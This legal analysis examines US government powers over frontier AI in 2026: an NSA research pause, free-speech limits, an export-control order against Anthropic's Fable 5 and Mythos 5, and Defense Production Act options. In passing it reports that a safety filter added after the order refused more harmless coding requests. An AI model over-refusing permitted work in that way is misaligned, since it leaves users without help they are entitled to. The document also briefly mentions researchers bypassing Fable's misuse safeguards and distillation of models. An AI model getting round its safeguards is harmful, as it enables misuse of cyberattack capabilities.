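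The companies were less direct in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, which did not mention a request or announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop both commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But they also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

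Three days later the NSA described its work with AI companies as protection against foreign spies. The agency was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports," according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). This does not rule out that it had asked for a pause in one field. The companies most likely did stop some research at the agency's request, though how much is uncertain.

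No official has publicly identified a statute as the basis for the request. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The Commerce Department, not the NSA, has usually regulated the spread of cryptography, through export controls.

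Classifying the research would be difficult too. The presidential order that governs most classification covers information that the government owns, controls or commissions. Mathematics that a company works out for itself is not covered unless the company agrees to do the work under a government contract.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a podcast that the government was right to claim the decision about who sees such work and when. Sources quoted by Geo News said some AI researchers and cryptographers were frustrated. One source said Anthropic had lost nearly two months and noted that some estimates placed Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, said "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the research themselves.

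Secrecy has sometimes worked even when researchers abroad were studying the same problem. In 1940 physicists in the United States withheld a finding that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Mark and Scher (2025) retell this episode in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how American law might constrain dangerous AI. The success of the secrecy depended on the German mistake, though, and American reactor work continued throughout.

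The NSA's request also did not cover training, so a company could stop looking for weaknesses in encryption and still train a model that would be better at finding them.

| Measure | Source of authority | Who was outside it | Whether work stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-splicing moratorium, 1974–75 | Request from scientists | Anyone who declined | Yes, for the named experiments |
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | Grant conditions | Privately funded laboratories | Only the prohibited experiments |
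| Cambridge moratorium and ordinance, 1976–77 | City council | Laboratories elsewhere | Yes, for months; the riskiest work stayed banned |
| Letter on cryptography, 1977 | Warning about export law | Anyone who kept results private | No, though some papers were delayed |
| Invention secrecy orders, 1978 | Federal statute | Inventors who did not seek patents | No; disclosure stopped for months |
| Review of cryptography papers, 1981 | Voluntary agreement | Anyone who declined | No |
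| Virus funding pause, 2014–17 | Control of grants | Privately funded laboratories | Partly; the NIH exempted 10 of 21 projects |
| Executive order on virus research, 2025 | Control of grants | Privately funded laboratories, pending a strategy | Partly; the NIH suspended dozens of studies |
| NSA request, 2026 | None identified | Companies that declined; foreign developers | Reportedly, at three companies |

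### Orders not to publish

Even with a statute, the government would face the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Courts are most hostile to prior restraints, which forbid publication in advance rather than punish it afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court described preventing such restraints as the main purpose of the guarantee.

In 1971, the US government asked the courts to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. Justice Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and courts still use his phrase as a test. Several justices also stressed that Congress had not authorised this kind of order.

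The government briefly won one such case, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even without access to government files. The act lets the government ask a court to block disclosure of that information. A federal trial judge blocked the article, partly because the government was relying on a specific statute, which it had not done in the Pentagon Papers case.

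The order lasted about six months. Another newspaper then published a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. The magazine printed the article that November.

The case shows how narrow the power to block publication is. Congress had passed a law on exactly this subject, the danger was a thermonuclear weapon, and the secret still became public. No equivalent statute would support an order against publishing AI research. The government would have particular trouble showing that the encryption weaknesses pose an "immediate" danger, since Anthropic and OpenAI have said that their findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public."

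### Source code as speech

In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Publishing a program's source code, its human-readable text, on the internet could count as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. He sued, and in 1996 a federal trial judge agreed that source code was speech.

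In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit upheld a ruling against the government's export licensing rules for encryption source code. Two of the three judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. They concluded that the licensing rules were a prior restraint on speech and lacked the necessary procedural safeguards. But the full court agreed to rehear the case, so the opinion no longer counted as precedent, and the government relaxed its export rules before the rehearing.

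Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it told judges to consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. A year later, the federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

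Under these cases, source code has some protection, but the government may regulate the code's effects if it has a good reason and does not restrict much more speech than necessary.

### Algorithms, weights and findings

Mark and Scher apply these precedents separately to different parts of AI development. They favour restrictions on dangerous AI, so any constitutional obstacle they find is worth taking seriously.

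Some argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, because engineers write them in readable programming languages, discuss them with colleagues and teach them to students. A court might give a company's proprietary code less protection than the academic encryption code in Bernstein v. United States, but engineers still use proprietary code to communicate ideas.

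Mark and Scher expect model weights to get less protection. Weights are instructions to a machine, and nobody discusses them number by number. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and read *Bernstein* as denying it protection, but the judges expressed no opinion on object code because Snuffle was source code.

The comparison is also open to question, because a digital film is a long list of numbers that nobody can read, yet it is clearly protected speech. The best answer is probably that a film file reproduces what its makers chose to express, whereas weights let a model produce an enormous range of outputs that its developer never chose. That answer is less convincing when a developer has deliberately trained a model to express a particular outlook. Mark and Scher also think that text a person produces with a model is likely to be protected as that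 person's speech, which gives opponents of regulation another argument.

Research findings have the strongest protection of the three. Mark and Scher conclude that a scheme to classify AI research would be a "classic prior restraint" and would survive only with hard evidence of severe danger. They found no clear precedent for restraining publication over a speculative risk, even an existential one. They are more optimistic about requiring approval before a company releases a model. Courts accept some licensing of speech if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, judges can review them and the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. But Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require such approval.

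### Training as conduct

The opposing view is that stopping a training run does not restrict speech. The company may still publish its code, describe its methods and argue that the government is wrong, but it may not run the computation. On this view, a training algorithm resembles the plans for a skyscraper, an example Mark and Scher use themselves. The plans communicate ideas between architects and engineers, but a city can still refuse permission to build. Similarly, a biologist has a right to publish a paper about a virus, but the Supreme Court has never recognised a constitutional right to carry out the experiment behind it.

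The government cannot avoid the First Amendment by restricting the tools of speech instead of the words. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. Language models exist largely to produce text, so developers could reasonably reply that a limit on training is more like that tax than like a building permit. Mark and Scher acknowledge that function and expression are harder to separate in a language model than in a skyscraper.

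The outcome would probably depend on why the government intervened. A limit on the number of operations in a training run applies regardless of what the model will later write. If a court treated this limit as a restriction on speech at all, it would probably apply the more lenient test for rules that don't depend on content. An order to stop training because a model might express unwelcome political opinions would almost certainly fail.

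A compulsory version of the NSA's pause would fall between these two, since it would single out a subject, cryptography, but because of the damage the results could cause. Courts sometimes uphold subject-based restrictions for national security. In 2010 the Supreme Court let Congress ban training designated terrorist groups to resolve disputes peacefully, without requiring proof that either group in the case planned an imminent attack. But that ban applied to help given to those groups and left people free to speak independently.

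The company in Texas would therefore have a fairly weak free-speech claim against a general limit on large training runs, but a much stronger one against an order to keep its research findings secret. Its better defence against a halt order would be that no statute authorised the order.

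## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and within hours the company switched both off for everyone. The department used export-control law, which lets officials impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect. The government had never used this law to control access to an AI model before.

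### How export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the permanent legal basis for the export controls run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), as Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) explained. BIS applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. With some exceptions, the regulations cover every item in the United States and every US-origin item anywhere in the world, according to the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Most can be exported without a licence. An exporter usually needs one only if the Commerce Control List restricts the item for its destination, or if the regulations restrict the buyer or the intended use.

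In January 2025 a Biden administration rule created an entry for model weights on the Commerce Control List. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule, and BIS did not enforce it. As a result, in June 2026 BIS was enforcing no entry on the list that covered Anthropic's models.

Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawful permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign nationals under the rule. *Deemed Export*, guidance from the research laboratory SLAC, gives examples such as letting a foreign colleague read the plans of controlled equipment or training that colleague to use it.

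The order to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, like the one Nvidia received in 2022. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* described the letters as a fairly regular tool for restricting sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The earlier letters usually dealt with specific buyers, and BIS often followed them with public restrictions. The June letter was broader than any before it.

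### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that a person close to the company had told Reuters that the government helped test Fable and approved its release.

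Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. He told the company that it needed an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located." *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by News Times, reported that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, it disabled both models for Americans too, but its older models stayed online.

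The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us," according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic considered the bypass minor and later reported that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could produce the same results. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. The public evidence favours Anthropic, but most of it comes from the company, and the government has not published its own.

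On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the order. In a second letter, he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos to its own foreign employees, and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Fable stayed restricted (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, presumably because officials knew exactly who would use it.

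Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. The government had used its power over who may receive a product to secure a change in the product, which also affected American customers.

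### The two legal grounds

Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* identified the two provisions Lutnick cited. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the 2018 act and covers "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The Commerce secretary must control their export and may use interim measures, such as telling a person that they need a licence. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

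The second provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), is a BIS regulation that lets the agency require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be used by, or diverted to, military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Section 4817 can support worldwide export controls, but only on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", according to FindLaw's text of the statute. That subsection requires a process involving the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, with a period for public comment. Officials must consider whether other countries are developing the same technology and how controls would affect its development in the United States. The military-intelligence rule requires no such process, but it covers a short list of countries and a narrow class of users. Citing both provisions does not let the government impose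 worldwide controls without the process that section 4817 requires.

The government could reply that interim controls would be pointless if it had to finish the whole process first. This has some force, since technology can spread while officials deliberate. But "interim" may only refer to the time between identifying a technology and publishing a permanent rule, since the statute describes interim controls as one way to control technology that the process has already identified.

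On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed this process and whether the department had tested competing models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but that BIS does not need their formal approval to send an "is informed" letter.

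The order's second ground, the military-intelligence rule, is defensible because that rule gives the power to BIS alone. The first ground, section 4817, is harder to defend because Congress required several departments to take part in deciding which technologies belong under that section, and reviewing a licence application is a separate step. Unless those departments had already identified Anthropic's models, or a category that includes them, the order probably has to rest on the military-intelligence rule.

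### Weights, answers and access

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published three days after the order, is the best-known case for the government's authority. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, thought the legal framework was "facially plausible". He considered three things the government might be trying to control.

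The model weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. A control on weights would affect foreign employees who work with them, but not ordinary customers, since the weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

The government could also try to control the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. If Fable told a foreign customer how to use controlled software for a cyberattack, the answer might be technology, and the customer would plainly have received it. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objected that the order restricted the models and did not mention particular answers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) added that Lutnick had not named any controlled item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use.

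This theory could justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking every answer, including help with a spreadsheet, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from the rest. Rozenshtein pointed out that this was the fact in dispute.

The most far-reaching part of the order restricted all access to a running model. Most of the legal criticism focuses on whether remote use is an export at all, which Rozenshtein thought "far from clear."

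### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Under the regulations, an export usually means sending or taking an item out of the United States. When a customer in Paris types a question, the model runs on a server elsewhere and only the answer reaches France, so the customer never possesses the model.

BIS had taken this view of remote computing for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they received no copy of the software or the technology behind it. The opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent the letter. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked this power.

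Neither point is conclusive, because an agency may change its interpretation and Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power that already exists. But courts give more weight to an interpretation that an agency has held consistently, and BIS had consistently held the opposite of the interpretation it needed in June.

Reddie, describing the problem from the government's side, says that capability crosses the border and that a foreign military may benefit from using a model even if it never obtains a copy. This security concern is reasonable, but it is a better argument for passing the House bill than for giving "export" a meaning that BIS had told companies for 17 years it did not have.

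### Whether access is a release

For a foreign national inside the United States, the question is whether using Fable counts as a "release" of technology. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" technology or source code, or receives them in a spoken or written exchange. When BIS adopted its current definition in 2016, it explained that neither a brief look at an item nor potential access to technology is necessarily a release. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights, design or source code.

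The government's best reply is that access to a model might gradually release the technology through distillation. In distillation, someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train another model, which picks up some of the first one's abilities. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this to its models.

The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed-export rule excludes object code even though a determined engineer can sometimes do this. The essay argues that if that possibility does not turn access into a release, the possibility of distillation should not either.

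The comparison helps Anthropic but is not conclusive, because BIS explicitly excluded object code and has no rule about distillation. A simpler objection is that distillation depends on collecting answers in bulk. The danger might therefore justify limits on bulk use or stricter checks on large customers, but it hardly shows that a foreign student in Ohio who asks one question has received controlled technology.

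### A military-intelligence rule for every foreigner

Even if access were an export, the government would need a reason to require a licence for it. Lutnick cited the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, which names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela and also covers embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. A military-intelligence user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. A military-intelligence use must involve developing, operating or maintaining certain military equipment in support of such an organisation, or a similar activity.

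Lutnick applied this rule to every foreign national. The government would justify that scope by citing the risk of "diversion". An agent of Russian military intelligence would not reveal that affiliation when opening an account, and someone in a friendly country could pass on whatever the model produced. If Anthropic could not tell who its users were, a worldwide restriction might be the only reliable one.

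There was also some public evidence of danger. Anthropic had warned about the hacking abilities of Mythos and kept an earlier version from wide release. A cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) argued that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. According to Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?*, one report attributed the order partly to fears that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue.

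A judge would probably accept the government's assessment of the danger. The government would have more trouble with the wording of the rule, which allows it to require licences for "specific exports". A restriction on all exports to everyone is not specific in any ordinary sense. The order cut off both Russian spies and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models at the time. And if the chance that a user might pass something on were enough to require a licence, the list of countries would have no purpose, because people can pass on almost anything useful.

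The licensing procedure was also a poor match. The rule requires applicants to report everything they know about the military-intelligence use of the item, but a company that wanted access for a Canadian programmer would have had nothing to report. BIS also reviews these applications with "a presumption of denial", so hardly anyone could expect to receive a licence, as was the case when the FDA invited applications for human cloning.

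### The exception for published software

The regulations do not cover software or technology that its owner has "published", meaning made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. They list subscriptions open to anyone who wants the information as one way to publish. The Harvard essay treats this as a plausible defence for Anthropic, since Fable was on general sale.

The defence is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic gave the public access to Fable but kept the software private, so nobody could copy the weights or pass them on. Mythos was not on general sale. But the argument exposes a difficulty for the government, which has a deemed export to control only if answering a subscriber's questions releases the model to that subscriber. If it does, answering questions from anyone who subscribes starts to look like publication.

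A company that posts its weights for anyone to download has a much better claim to the exception for published material. Export law therefore treats a release that cannot be undone more leniently than a service the developer can switch off. BIS could change this by rule. It already controls some published encryption software and certain computer files for making guns.

Congress has protected "informational materials", such as books and films, from restrictions under IEEPA. The Harvard essay says the export regulations lack this limit. However, Section 4817 has a version of it, because the Commerce secretary may not use that section to control technology described in the same part of IEEPA. Nobody knows whether a court would count a model or its answers as informational materials.

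### Getting a court to decide

A judge might never hear these arguments in their ordinary form. Because of the 2018 exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, someone challenging an "is informed" letter cannot use that act to make two standard arguments against agencies: that BIS should have invited comments, or that its reasoning was arbitrary. *Loper Bright* also helps less than usual, because the Supreme Court based that decision on the act's judicial review provisions, which do not apply here.

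A challenger can still make constitutional claims. It could argue, for example, that an order restricting a language model violates the First Amendment. It can also argue that the agency acted entirely outside its legal powers, but the Supreme Court made clear in *NRC v. Texas* (2025) that such claims rarely succeed. The challenger must show that the agency exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute. A debatable reading of "release" would probably not be enough. The ban on controlling informational materials is at least a specific prohibition, so an argument based on it might be one of the more useful ones in court, even though it seems marginal on the merits. The government would answer that the ban limits only section 4817, not the military-intelligence rule.

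The company that did sue was Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer based in San Jose. Its software, which helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases, depended on Anthropic's models. The company is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential," according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

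Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban*, 2026). Legion also disputed that access to the models counted as a release, and raised the informational-materials argument. It dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so the suit produced no ruling. No other court appears to have ruled on the order.

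Anthropic chose to negotiate, as the law firm HSF Kramer noted. The company had reasons to avoid a lawsuit. It had just filed confidentially to go public, and it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Negotiation got the controls lifted in 18 days. A court could have moved that fast only on an emergency request, and Anthropic would have had to persuade a judge to overrule the government on national security.

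### The next letter

Politico warned in June that the move, if unchallenged, "could embolden the agency" to restrict other advanced models, according to Political Wire's *Trump's Anthropic Restrictions May Be Illegal* (2026). Kessler's testimony a month later supported this warning. When a member of Congress asked whether the government could make the next company cooperate with its voluntary pre-release model reviews, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models."

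A threat like this works even if the legal theory behind it is weak. A developer with hundreds of millions of customers would lose a great deal in the weeks before any ruling, and the government could withdraw the order before a judge ruled on the merits. But Kessler's remark might help a future challenger keep a case from being dismissed as moot after a withdrawal, because it suggests that BIS would send such a letter again.

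Developers also have little way of knowing what would provoke another letter. Hoefer distinguishes between two standards the government might use. Under the first, which Anthropic assumed in its defence, the government would restrict a model only if it gives an adversary abilities that other available models do not. Under the second, it would restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, whatever else is on the market. Hoefer takes the second standard seriously because officials cannot take back an ability once it has spread, and waiting for proof that it is new could mean acting too late. But under that standard, nearly every frontier model could need a licence.

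BIS could choose between these standards openly. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category on the control list, which would let the agency publish the technical features that concern it while it works on a permanent rule. When a member of Congress asked whether BIS should put more effort into rulemaking, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

### Whether a letter could reach the Texas run

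The Texas company is training a model for internal use and has no customers who would lose access. Most of the legal problems with the June order concerned customers, so a letter about this company's foreign researchers would have a stronger legal basis than the June order had.

Because the weights are in the United States, they fall within the general scope of the regulations if they count as software or technology. The exemption for scientific research would not help, because it covers results that researchers intend to publish, and once a company decides to keep its results secret they can come under the regulations. According to both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay, giving someone access to weights probably releases technology. BIS could therefore tell the company that its foreign researchers need licences before they handle the weights. It could do the same for the source code used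 in training. The requirement could take effect on the day the letter arrived, well within the 29-day run.

The company's one good technical objection would be that weights are object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes. Mark and Scher's comparison of weights to object code would support this argument. If a court agreed, handing weights to a foreign researcher in Texas would not be a deemed export. The Biden administration put weights in the technology part of the control list, which supports the government, but BIS has abandoned the rule that did so.

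The government would also have to justify the letter for each nationality. It could more easily claim a risk of diversion to Chinese military intelligence for a Chinese researcher than for a Canadian one. A letter covering every foreign employee would be as hard to reconcile with the words "specific exports" as the June order was.

Even a valid letter would not stop the computation. Anthropic shut its models down because it could not sort its customers by nationality that evening. The Texas company has far fewer people to sort and already keeps records on its employees' right to work, so it could remove the foreign researchers and leave the computation to citizens and permanent residents. If the foreign researchers were essential, the work might slow or stall, and losing safety staff could make the computation more dangerous. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights might exclude some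 of the people needed to fix the problems that worried the government. Lutnick's second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, which suggests that officials came to see this risk too.

BIS would have much clearer authority if the company tried to copy the weights to a data centre abroad, because that would be an export in the ordinary sense. The regulations also restrict some activities by Americans that involve no export, but only those connected with weapons proliferation or with certain foreign military-intelligence uses and users, so they do not cover training a model in Texas for the company's own use.

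## Powers that could reach training: defence production, chips and emergencies

Export law let officials control who could use Anthropic's models, but it gave them no way to stop a computation inside the United States. In its 2024 survey, LawAI looked for older laws that might do more. It ranked the Defense Production Act (DPA) first and export controls second, and it also considered IEEPA, the emergency-powers law, promising. It rated the Communications Act and the Atomic Energy Act lower.

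Events since then have mostly strengthened LawAI's conclusion that existing law could not support a full licensing system. President Trump revoked the only federal order that required reports on training, Congress let most of the DPA lapse for a time, and the Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA. But the government used two other bodies of law in new ways, one against Chinese customers of foreign data centres and the other against Anthropic as a military supplier.

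### Reports on training runs

Congress passed the DPA in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could steer industry towards military needs. The law's definition of "national defense" has since grown to include energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. BIS, the export-control bureau, normally uses it to survey industries that matter to the armed forces. In November 2026, for example, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on what was holding back 3D printing for defence, according to Newsroom America.

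President Biden put the section to a new use in October 2023, when his executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to require ongoing reports from companies that were developing the most capable models or intended to. The order set the initial threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure California later adopted. The reports had to describe the training, who held the model weights and how the company protected them, and the results of safety tests. Commerce had begun demanding reports by late January 2024. That September, BIS proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports, which would also have covered runs planned for the next six months. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule.

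Critics argued that a law about production could not support restrictions. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and less government, called the reporting scheme a "backdoor licensing regime" in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*. It also argued that AI had little proven connection to national defence, noting that nobody had yet claimed a $5 million prize for a model that could match a gold medallist at the Mathematical Olympiad. That argument is weaker now, because by July 2025 the Pentagon had signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic alone.

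The first argument has a different weakness, since a duty to report does not restrict anything. LawAI thought the public arguments against the order were legally dubious, though it called the order's indefinite duration unusual because earlier surveys had recorded an industry at a single point in time. A court would probably have upheld a demand for reports on training, since the section gives the president wide discretion over what he needs to know. But an official who read a report on the Texas run would need another power to stop the run.

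Competitors who agree to limit what they produce normally risk an antitrust suit. Section 708 gives them a defence if they act under a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. LawAI suggested that AI companies could use it to agree on a pause, or on a common pace for increasing the size of training runs.

### Moving chips to other work

Title I of the DPA contains two stronger powers. The priorities power lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other work. An order rated "DX" comes before one rated "DO", and both come before unrated orders. Officials used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to get masks and ventilators sooner. The allocations power lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defence. LawAI found that no president had used it since the end of the Cold War.

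If the Texas company rented its chips, the Pentagon could place a priority order for the same computing time, and the cloud provider would have to serve the Pentagon first. This would probably not work if the company owned its chips, because the regulations let a supplier refuse a priority order for a service that it performs only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years.

An allocation order would be more direct. LawAI described two versions, in which the government could either give scarce chips only to companies that met its licensing conditions or order companies that did not meet them to put other work first. The existing regulations describe a kind of allocation order, called a directive, that can prohibit the use of a facility or divert it from one purpose to another. Read literally, the regulations cover an order to switch off a training run. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed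 such an order could go to prison for up to a year.

The Defense Production Act has a precedent for stopping private projects. In October 1950 officials used the new Act to forbid builders from starting bowling alleys, racetracks and other places of amusement, to save materials for defence.

The main obstacle to following that precedent is that the officials were dealing with a shortage. Before the government can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that meeting defence needs in any other way would cause appreciable hardship in that market. Advanced chips might well satisfy these conditions, but the president could not base either finding on a fear that the finished model would be dangerous.

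If officials stopped the Texas run and left the chips idle, they would not be allocating anything. They would have a better case if they moved the chips to military work, but a judge might ask whether the shortage was the real reason. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because it found the Commerce Department's explanation contrived. LawAI called the use of Title I to license AI "unprecedentedly aggressive" and thought it unlikely. Title I is still the closest thing in existing law to an order halting domestic training, if officials can truthfully say the armed forces need the chips.

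Officials have so far shown more interest in using the Act to make companies supply things. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic provide its models without restrictions. Defence officials also considered using it to reinstate Jensen Huang at Nvidia, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. The law gives the president no power over a private company's personnel, but an administration official told The Washington Post that it could force Nvidia to shift production.

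### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the DPA, including section 705 and Title I, expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, by the count of Taxpayers for Common Sense, but let it lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. During the 2025 lapse, the law firm Haynes Boone told government contractors in *Defense Production Act Lapse* that the loss of the power to issue priority ratings would probably be the change that affected them most.

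A defence bill in December 2025 extended the Defense Production Act to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). Congress then extended it to 11 December in a stopgap spending law (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026), which the president signed on 2 September (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). The Act was therefore in force in early December 2026 but had only days left. A pending bill would extend it by five years and change several of its terms (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*).

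The government was still using the Act that October, when the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under Title III, which funds subsidies and purchases (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). The government could attach safety conditions to similar funding for AI hardware, but a company could avoid them by declining the money.

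A lapse would end the powers to demand reports and allocate chips, but the section on voluntary agreements has no expiry date, so AI companies could still agree to a pause with the president's approval.

### The November 2026 chip rule

BIS has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in another country. The bureau's old advisory opinions on remote computing allowed this, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap.

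The rule regulates the movement and use of chips rather than declaring that renting one out is an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explained that a licence may also become necessary later, if a data centre abroad starts serving such a customer with chips it already has. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence.

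"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. At the speed assumed for the Texas run, 760 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model.

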